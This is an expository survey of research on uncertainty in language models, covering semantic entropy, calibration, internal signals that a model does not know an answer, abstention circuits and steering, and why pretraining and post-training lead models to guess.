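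Suppose the ten answers are ten different wordings of "Paris". If each wording counts as a separate outcome with a share of 0.1, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Grouping by meaning leaves one group with a share of 1, so the semantic entropy is zero.

Now suppose the model answers Paris seven times, Lyon twice and Nice once. The shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 nats to the entropy over meanings, for a total of 0.80. If all ten wordings differ, the entropy over texts is still 2.30 nats, so only the entropy over meanings shows that the model gave conflicting answers.

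Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random draw. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for entropy over texts and 69.8% for P(True).

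The grouping step can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

### Consistent errors

The main weakness of semantic entropy is that it misses errors when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five wrong answers all have the same meaning, so their semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and do not claim to detect errors that a model has learned from its training data.

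*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same in all 15 further samples. According to figures cited in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 88.2%, but self-consistent errors with only 46.1%, slightly worse than guessing. This is expected because self-consistent errors have almost no semantic entropy by definition, while some correct answers vary.

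Common misconceptions are a natural source of such errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that wrong answers on TruthfulQA had higher average semantic entropy than right ones, as expected (0.115 versus 0.060 nats), but semantic entropy distinguished the two with an AUROC of only 58%.

Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi used Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off, and sampled eight answers to each question. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on one set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 37.9% to 50.9%. The effect persisted when Althoubi compared only problems that the model had got wrong at least twice in both modes.

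Reasoning also made errors rarer. The models got fewer than half the samples right on 36.9% of questions without reasoning and on 13.6% with it. So a reasoning model makes fewer errors to catch, but disagreement between its samples is a weaker sign of them.

The evidence on how far to trust agreement is mixed. Müller and colleagues also sampled ten answers per prompt and found that, of their four methods, only the share of answers that agreed matched accuracy well on science and maths questions, including GPQA. But Althoubi cites measurements by Ding showing that when more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a question from a subset of GPQA, the model was wrong 48% of the time. That figure is rough, because Ding's data came from students' own runs, with no record of the exact model versions. The question format may also matter, because Müller and colleagues had the models judge each answer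 option separately as right or wrong.

### A fair coin and an unknown birthday

Even a perfectly calibrated probability may not show why a model is uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, while aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the world. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) notes that more data of the same kind can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The boundary between them depends on what information the model receives. A coin toss is random to someone who sees only the coin, but perhaps not to someone with exact measurements of the throw.

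Suppose a model has to predict whether a fair coin will land heads. The best prediction is 50% heads and 50% tails, and no amount of study will improve it. Now suppose it has to say whether a particular stranger was born in the first or second half of the year. Without any information about the stranger, the best prediction is again about 50% for each, but the answer is already fixed and could be found on a birth certificate.

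The two predictions contain the same numbers, so no formula applied to them can tell the cases apart. Semantic entropy can't either, since answers split evenly between two meanings give 0.69 nats whatever the reason for the split. It measures a mixture of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Semantic Energy* says that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty, but it would also be high for a model guessing at a birthday, where the uncertainty is epistemic.

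The distinction matters for deciding when a model should abstain. "50%" is a complete answer when a model is asked the chance that a fair coin lands heads, but a model that is guessing at a birthday should say that it doesn't know. Ma and colleagues tried to tell the two cases apart by the size of the logits, but ordinary training gives that size no fixed meaning.

### Predicting pairs of answers

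Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty by changing the training data. They collect two independent answers to each question and train the model to predict the first answer, then the second given the first. They compare seeing the first answer to a student peeking at someone else's, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer.

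Two independent answers about the coin come from two separate tosses, so seeing that the first landed heads does not change the prediction for the second. Two independent answers about the birthday come from two people who know the stranger. If the first says "first half of the year", the second will say the same, so a model trained on many such pairs learns to copy the first answer.

| | Coin: "heads" | Birthday: "first half" |
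|---|---|---|
| Probability without peeking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability after seeing the same answer | 0.5 | 1 |
| First number divided by second | 1 | 0.5 |

After training, the model no longer needs a second person's answer. A program takes the model's own answer, shows it to the model as if it were someone else's, and measures how much the answer's probability rises. Johnson and colleagues call the ratio in the last row the cheat-corrected confidence.

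They prove that if the model is calibrated on pairs, 1 minus this ratio is an upper limit on its average chance of giving an answer that the people who supplied the training answers would never give. This limit is 0 for the coin and 50% for the half-year. For the exact birthday, the probability is about 1/365 without peeking and 1 with peeking, so the limit is 99.7%. A system can abstain unless the limit is below, say, 5%.

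Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small images that more than 50 people had labelled. Some of the images are ambiguous to people, and others are only hard for the network. They measured the gap between each method's estimate of its own squared error and the actual squared error. The gap was 0.009 for the better of their two pair-trained networks, 0.039 for an ensemble of eight networks, and 0.377 for the evidential method of Sensoy and colleagues.

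They also trained a small transformer on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were randomly chosen true statements, such as that the digit is even or how it is spelled, so a low probability could mean either that the model didn't know the digit or that many true answers were possible. The share of false statements was usually within the predicted limit. Occasionally the ratio was above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases it reached about 10,000, mostly when the sampled answer was malformed.

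The method needs two independent answers per question. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends it to predicting quantities and proves that a model trained on only one answer per input can estimate the total uncertainty but cannot separate the epistemic part from the rest. This requirement is a serious obstacle for language models, because ordinary text rarely contains two independent replies to the same prompt, and many web pages are copied from one another. The guarantee also covers only what the sources would say, so if both people in each pair share a misconception, the model will learn to repeat it with full confidence.

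Researchers still disagree about how far any method can measure epistemic uncertainty. One argument is that current estimates are fundamentally incomplete because they leave out a model's systematic bias. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that the estimates can still be trusted locally, as long as they are themselves calibrated.

### Are token probabilities beliefs?

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, object to reading a model's token probabilities as probabilities of events. In their example, a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, and there are three reasonable values for the probability of the token "heads", depending on the model's task.

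Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. If the task is to continue a text, the probability of the token "heads" should match how often writers mention heads, which may differ from how often the coin lands that way. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, for example, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. If the task is to predict the toss correctly as often as possible, the model should give "heads" a probability of 100%. Always saying heads is right 60% of the time, whereas saying heads in 60% of cases and tails in 40% is right only 52% of the time. The model should state the 60% figure only if the task is to report the odds, and it should do so in the text of its answer.

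Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, while post-training mostly rewards good responses. Wagner and Abend therefore argue that if a post-trained model assigns 100% probability to an answer with a 60% chance of being right, it is doing what it was trained to do, and calling it overconfident is a category error. They recommend asking the model to state probabilities in its answer, though they concede that these stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated at present.

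Results on opinion questions are similar. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared the first-token probabilities of Qwen3 models with the distribution of people's answers to the same questions. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the pretrained version was closer to the human distribution than the post-trained version, although the largest pretrained model was only slightly closer than a uniform distribution.

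*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reply, arguing that pretraining on text produces calibrated answers as a by-product. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70%, counting all wordings, on a group of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the average training loss on the choice between that answer and all others from 0.696 to 0.673. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict before its first token how likely it is to end up with each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. They assume that training finds these improvements, and have only partial proofs that it does.

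More than 650 experiments tested the theory on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers per question. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated over meanings when they answered trivia and maths questions directly, and small models did about as well as large ones. As the theory allows, calibration often failed after post-training with rewards or preferences. It also failed when models reasoned through maths problems step by step, since a model can't predict the result of a long calculation in advance. In these cases pretrained models were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but only slightly more common than the next.

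This is strong evidence that, when answers are short, a pretrained model's probabilities can show how likely its answers are to be right. The evidence does not cover subjects that most writers get wrong, because the same training would reward the model for repeating their mistake. For post-trained models, the results largely support Wagner and Abend.

Still, a probability can carry information about correctness even if the model was not trained to make it a measure of confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that post-trained models from 2022 looked badly calibrated, but that dividing all their logits by 2.5 before the softmax largely corrected this on three tests. Müller and colleagues point out that this kind of correction fails once the probabilities have collapsed to nearly the same value for every question.

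The relation between token probability and correctness can reverse within one model. In Althoubi's experiments with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a higher probability for the answer's tokens was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. Anyone who uses token probabilities as a confidence score therefore has to check them against questions with known answers, using the same model and reasoning setting.

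## Do models carry an internal signal that they do not know?

Language models carry internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones and answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Researchers can make a model answer or decline by changing these signals. It is harder to show that any of these signals represents ignorance rather than something that often accompanies it, such as an obscure name.

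### What it takes to represent ignorance

A model's internal vectors correlate with many things that may play no part in its answer. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that internal activity represents a property of the input. The activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. A car's fuel gauge meets all three criteria because the needle moves with the fuel level, the driver relies on it, and it can stick and show the wrong level.

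Researchers test what information a model's internal vectors carry by training a small classifier, called a probe, on them. They might record the vectors for 1,000 questions, label each question by whether the model answers it correctly, and train the probe on half of them. If the probe also predicts the labels of the other half, the vectors carry information about whether the model answers correctly.

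Testing whether a model uses information about a property requires an intervention. Harding proposes removing that information from a vector, leaving the rest of the vector alone, and checking whether the model then does its task worse. This is difficult because one vector carries information about many properties, so removing one can damage others. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the information either, so the intervention has to ensure that no plausible probe can recover it.

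Misrepresentation is the most disputed criterion. Harding includes it because a theory of representation should explain a model's failures as well as its successes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. The criterion seems worth keeping for ignorance. When a model makes a false commitment, meaning that it gives a definite answer where it should have abstained, the signal of ignorance may have been missing, unused or wrong, and each fault would need a different repair.

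Even a signal that meets all three criteria might not be a degree of belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, accept that probes can predict from a model's vectors, better than chance, whether a statement is true, but point out that this would also be possible if the model had something like desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. A belief-like state might also lack degrees, whereas "the model is 70% confident" assigns a number to a proposition. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but find the evidence inconclusive.

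### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signs that a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2, an open model from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

Ferrando and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them respond to one recognisable kind of content. They scored each feature by the difference between how often it was active on known names and on unknown ones, so a feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown names would score 0.85. The features that best separated known from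 unknown names were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name.

One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The second feature was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These features carry information about whether the model can recall facts about a name.

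To test whether the model uses this information, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction to its internal vectors, a technique called steering, raised refusals to nearly 100% for every kind of name. Adding the known-name direction lowered them slightly.

The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own, so steering alone shows only that adding a large vector in this direction can cause refusals. In a second experiment, which comes closer to Harding's test, Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, so the model evidently relies on that direction when it refuses. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

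Part of the mechanism involves attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. Some heads normally copy facts from the position of a name to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. Steering towards "unknown" made these heads attend less to the name, even for names the model could otherwise recall facts about.

The features came from the pretrained model, before developers had trained it to decline anything. The distinction between known and unknown names therefore seems to arise in pretraining, perhaps because treating the two differently helps the model predict text. Chat training then appears to connect this signal to refusals.

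The internal signal is more weakly connected to what the model says about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it favoured "Yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted this answer only slightly.

### A default "can't answer" circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". Asked the same thing as a chat assistant, it apologised that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. The circuit behind the apology works roughly as follows:

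1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups.
4. Once the "can't answer" features are weak enough, other features determine the reply. For Michael Jordan, these lead to "Basketball".

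The assistant therefore declines by default, and a familiar name overrides that default. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The circuit can also misfire without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They suppressed the "can't answer" features, so the model made a plausible guess. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the misfiring features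 strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined without intervention when asked about the less famous Josh Batson.

This is a good example of misrepresentation, but only one example. The features marked an answer as known when it wasn't, this error affected the rest of the model, and correcting the features stopped the model from committing to an answer it didn't know. Lindsey and colleagues report that they needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, and that activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

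A small replication, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, supports the steering result but not the idea of a compact circuit. It took 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and added them to the Batkin prompt at double strength. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. But removing these features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 points, and removing the same number of random features lowered it by 29. The replication used a pretrained model, which had no default refusal, so it provides little evidence about circuits that chat training creates.

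### The margin between answering and abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined why models, if they carry such signals, still answer questions that they shouldn't. They studied ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that typically open an abstention, such as the beginning of "Unanswerable", and all other tokens. They identified the abstention tokens by collecting the first tokens of the models' own abstentions on 1,000 unanswerable questions.

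They define the commit-abstain margin for a prompt x as

Δ(x) = (highest logit among commitment tokens) − (highest logit among abstention tokens).

The model leans towards answering when the margin is zero or more, and towards abstaining when it is negative. For one unanswerable question, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a margin of +3.25, so its most probable first token for an answer was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as its most probable first token for an abstention. Although the margin describes only the first token, its sign matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

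Nguyen and colleagues tested the margin on three sets of 1,000 questions. One contains questions with no definitive answer. Another pairs each question with a passage, and some of the passages look relevant but lack the answer. The third contains questions that require facts from several documents, and they used versions with a necessary document missing.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. The AUROC ranged from 0.640 for a small Llama model on the misleading passages to 0.913 for a Qwen model on the questions with missing documents. Because a program can calculate the margin from the model's last internal vector, that vector must carry information about answerability. But the margin was zero or higher on 27% of unanswerable questions, with a range of 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

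### Early commitment and late correction

Nguyen and colleagues next looked for the parts of each model that produce the margin. A transformer layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Each of these components adds its output to a running vector, from which the model calculates the logits at the end. The margin is therefore approximately a sum:

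Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x),

where v_k is the contribution of component k and κ collects a few remaining terms. A positive contribution favours answering, and a negative one favours abstaining.

To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each one, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (unchanged). They adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the adjustment twice, once with a pressure to close every gate and once with a pressure to open them. Components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close count as commitment-promoting, and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open count as abstention-promoting. Together they form what the researchers call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, with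 a median of 5.2%.

Components that promote commitment tend to come earlier than those that promote abstention. About two thirds of the way through the layers, every model had more than twice as many of the first kind as of the second, and the numbers became nearly equal only towards the end. The running total of contributions also favoured answering over the first 80% of the layers, even for questions on which the model eventually abstained. The total then dropped sharply when the model abstained, but kept rising for a while when the model made a false commitment. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the correction often comes too late and is too weak to overturn the earlier commitment.

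The timing is well supported, but the last layers also choose the words of a reply, so some of the late movement towards abstention might be the model putting an earlier decision into words.

It is also doubtful that the abstention-promoting components detect ignorance. Nguyen and colleagues derive that a gate tends to close when its component contributes more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. A component can therefore count as abstention-promoting because it opposes answering most strongly on questions the model should answer, the reverse of what a detector of ignorance would do.

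Their other experiments fit this reading. Removing the abstention-promoting components changed many decisions from abstaining to answering but lowered the AUROC by only 0.03. Removing the commitment-promoting components lowered it by 0.17, while removing the same number of random components lowered it by 0.069. Most of the information about answerability therefore seems to be in the commitment-promoting components. This resembles the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining is the default and recognizing a name allows the model to answer.

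Amplifying the components, by a factor of up to 3, produced a trade-off between false commitment and false abstention, which is abstaining on an answerable question:

| | False abstention | False commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged models | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |

In both cases, amplification adds about as many errors as it prevents. It changes how often the models answer, but hardly makes them better at selecting which questions to answer.

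Amplifying the commitment components by a factor of 10 or more eliminated nearly all false abstentions, but amplifying the abstention components left many false commitments even at a factor of 1,000. Transformers rescale the running vector between layers, so a component amplified this much outweighs everything that earlier layers added. The abstention components evidently cannot guarantee an abstention even when they dominate the vector.

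### A policy that reads the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to decide when a model should abstain. The network takes each circuit component's contribution and a few summary statistics as input, and estimates the probability that the question is answerable. The system abstains if the estimate falls below a threshold.

This policy made the right decision on 81.4% of test questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A similar network that read random components reached about 69%, so the choice of components matters. HaMI, an existing detector that reads a model's full internal vectors, averaged about 79%. The individual contributions evidently contain information that is lost when the model adds them up.

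False abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If the test questions were evenly split between answerable and unanswerable, as the other figures suggest, false commitments fell much less, from 29.6% to about 24.5%. Most of the improvement would then come from answering questions that the models had needlessly declined. That is useful, but it would mean the method reduces invented answers less than the study's title suggests.

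The policy also improved decisions on two question sets absent from its training. On HotpotQA, which resembles the training questions that need several documents, average accuracy rose from about 87% to 92%. On SelfAware, it rose from about 67% to 76%. These averages include two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, for which Nguyen and colleagues located new circuits and trained new policies.

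They list several limitations. The study covers unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones. The margin describes the model's state before it starts to write and only partly explains changes of course during an answer. The list of abstention tokens may miss some ways of abstaining. The circuit describes the effects of groups of components but does not explain each component.

### Ambiguous, unknown and harmful queries

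A model may also decline to answer because a question is ambiguous or a request is harmful. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared these cases with missing knowledge, mainly in the reasoning model Qwen3-4B. They built pairs of queries that differ in only one respect. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, but adding "2006" before "film" makes it clear. For missing knowledge they replaced real names with fictional ones, and for harm, harmful actions with harmless ones.

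For each kind of query, researchers averaged the model's internal vectors over 64 queries that call for abstention and over 64 paired queries that are answerable. The difference between the two averages gives an abstention direction. Adding these directions in the middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting them made it abstain less. Random directions had no such effect. In one example, a user asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, and the model confidently gave a wrong date. With an abstention direction added, it asked which bill the user meant.

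Subtracting the direction for one type of query also changed how the model responded to other types. When asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the model initially reasoned that it didn't recall any such character. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it answered that the actress Emily Lacey played her. Both the character and the actress are made up. Subtracting the direction for ambiguity also made the model abstain less often on unknown names, but hardly affected its refusals of harmful requests.

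Itai and colleagues measured the overlap between directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the most effective layers, the cosine was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Random directions in a space of this size typically have cosines of about 0.02, so the directions do overlap, but only slightly.

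Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found much more overlap than Itai and colleagues did. In six models, the cosine between the directions for missing knowledge and harm reached 0.70 to 0.79. The results probably differ because Son and colleagues kept only examples in which all six models declined both the unknown and the harmful query and answered the matched known and harmless queries. Their directions therefore also represent the upcoming refusal, whereas Itai and colleagues included queries that the model went on to answer.

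### One signal of ignorance or one habit of declining?

These directions probably share a general tendency to decline. A model may refuse to explain how to pick a lock even though it could, so ignorance can hardly be what that refusal has in common with its response to a question about a made-up novel. Son and colleagues also found that the shared direction made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. Words that fit a particular reason for refusing, such as "illegal" and "privacy" for harmful requests, depended on a separate component that emerged mainly in the last layers.

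*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar result by steering. Several geometrically different directions all made models decline more often, even on harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models declined, from citing a policy to asking for missing context.

Separate signals could still trigger a shared tendency to decline. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* found a direction that separates answerable maths and programming prompts from impossible ones, in models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for refusing harmful requests, and steering along it changed whether models treated a problem as impossible. The simplest explanation of these results is that models have separate signals for unfamiliar names, impossible problems and harmful requests, and that these signals trigger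 a partly shared tendency to decline.

The example of Susie Trenton does not fit this account perfectly. Steering changed the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, and the model now called her one of the main characters. The shared component might therefore affect what the model treats as known, not just whether it declines to answer. But a model pushed towards answering may write whatever reasoning leads to an answer.

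The overlap also complicates the evidence from probes. Son and colleagues trained a probe to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested it on questions about known and unknown things. It classified 80% to 86% of them correctly, although its training included no examples of missing knowledge. Conversely, a probe trained on missing knowledge classified only 58% to 63% of the harmful and harmless requests correctly, where guessing gives 50%. A probe that seems to detect ignorance may thus be detecting that the model is about to decline. To rule this out, researchers need to test the probe on questions that the model answers.

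A developer who weakens the shared component to stop a model from refusing harmless requests may also make it invent more answers. Conversely, Itai and colleagues warn that trying to reduce needless abstention could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Familiarity or knowledge?

A more basic objection is that these signals track how familiar a name is, or what form a question takes, rather than whether the model knows the answer. The experiments give this objection a good deal of support. Ferrando and colleagues compared names the model knew several facts about with names it knew no facts about. Itai and colleagues and Son and colleagues both used fictional things as examples of missing knowledge. In all three studies, a detector of unfamiliar names would do well without any information about particular facts.

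The Commit-Abstain study has a related problem. Its questions have no definitive answer or come with text that lacks the necessary information, and each question's label is the same for all ten models. The margin and the trained policy therefore measure whether a question is answerable, not what a particular model has learned.

The model recognized Karpathy's name but could not name a paper by him. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the circuit reflects awareness of the model's own knowledge or a plausible guess based on the names in the question. The replication in Gemma adds a case of confident error, in which the model's top prediction for an Arabic sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location was Dubai. Adding the Eiffel Tower's features to a sentence about a made-up tower raised the probability of "Dubai" from 2.8% to 7.5%. The features evidently transfer whatever answer the model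 associates with the name, even if it is wrong.

The best evidence that models carry something more specific comes from another experiment by Ferrando and colleagues. They took only the questions that a Gemma chat model had answered rather than declined, and looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature, measured before the answer began, separated the two with an AUROC of 73.2%. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". Because the model had answered every question, this feature can't simply reflect a coming refusal. Familiarity could still explain part of the result, since models make more mistakes about obscure films and songs. The same doubt applies to P(IK), the trained estimate of whether a model will answer correctly.

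A fairer test would keep the name fixed and vary the fact. Researchers could ask a model for a famous person's profession, which it can answer, and for the title of that person's first paper, which it can't. The name is equally familiar in both questions, so a signal that differs between them would have to depend on the fact. In the Karpathy example, the "known answer" features were less active than for Jordan, which might reflect such a signal but could just as well reflect that Karpathy is less famous.

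## How does training teach a model to say "I don't know", and why does it still guess?

Training teaches a language model to say "I don't know" by raising the probability of those words after questions like the ones it gets wrong. Models still guess for two main reasons. Pretraining favours a plausible continuation whether or not the model has learned the fact, and much of post-training gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

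### Guessing begins in pretraining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, 2026). One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce them even if the training text contained no errors.

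Their main theorem relates writing valid text to recognising it. Imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if a program labels an item valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem states that

error rate of the model's own text ≥ 2 × (share of test items mislabelled) − |V|/|E| − δ.

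Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures miscalibration. δ is the difference between the share of the model's own texts above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of training texts above it. The factor of two appears because valid texts make up only half of the test.

Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person who never appeared in the training text. When people write about such birthdays, they give the right date 90% of the time and say "I don't know" 10% of the time. There are two valid replies and 364 wrong dates. A model that has learned only this pattern says "I don't know" 10% of the time and spreads the other 90% over 365 dates, about 0.247% each. Only "I don't know" is above the threshold of 1/364, or 0.275%, so the program labels only that reply as valid. It mislabels the correct date, which makes up 45% of the test items. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error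 rate of 2 × 45% − 0.5% − 0, or 89.5%. The model's actual error rate is 89.8%.

Pretraining rewards this model for matching the text, so it learns to admit ignorance as often as people do in its training data. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong, which the theorem allows because that model's δ would be 0.9.

The result assumes that the training text contains no errors, that the set of plausible texts is finite, and that wrong replies far outnumber valid ones. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, in the sense that δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces this calibration because a simple adjustment would otherwise lower the training loss, which is the same reason Nakkiran and colleagues give. Real training text does contain errors, which should lead the model to make more errors.

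Their other theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It assumes that each question has one right answer, which is chosen at random, independently of the other answers, and can be written in only one way. Then, with at least 99% probability, the model's error rate is no lower than the share of training examples that contain a fact seen exactly once, minus δ and two terms that are small when there are many possible answers and many training examples. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

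The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in a large sample belong to people mentioned only once, roughly 20% of further mentions will concern people not in the sample. A calibrated model can only guess at those birthdays. This lower limit on its error rate is nearly exact, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated algorithm whose error rate barely exceeds it.

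The theorem does not explain every hallucination. Models often invent references to books and articles, although most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to models that represent the facts poorly. Their simplest example is an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model can't distinguish them and must be wrong at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind".

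Both theorems apply only to calibrated models. Post-training can reduce hallucinations by making a model say "I don't know" more often than people do in the training text, but this makes the model less calibrated in this sense.

### Training on examples of ignorance

The simplest way to teach a model to say "I don't know" is to train it on examples. Suppose that, after a question about an obscure birthday, the only two candidates for the next token are "March", with a logit of 3, and "I", with a logit of 0. "I" then has a probability of 4.7%. Each training example that answers such a question with "I don't know" raises the logit of "I" and lowers that of "March". Once the logit of "I" is 1 higher than that of "March", its probability is 73%, but the model still starts a date in the other 27% of cases. Some researchers add a special token for admitting ignorance to the vocabulary, but it shares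 probability with the other tokens in the same softmax.

Training changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so the examples also affect its answers to other questions that produce similar internal vectors. This is probably how a few thousand examples can teach a model to say "I don't know" in response to a signal it already has, such as the features for unknown names in Gemma.

The examples have to match what the particular model knows. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, point out that ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to give the correct answer to every question, including questions whose answers it never learned. The model may learn from this that it should always produce an answer. Their method has three steps:

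1. The model answers every question in the training set, and a program compares its answers with the correct ones.
2. The program adds "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
3. The model trains on the extended answers with the usual cross-entropy loss.

One variant of R-Tuning trains the model to express uncertainty instead of answering. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning as broadly adopted and uses this variant, with "I don't know" as the target for questions beyond the model's knowledge.

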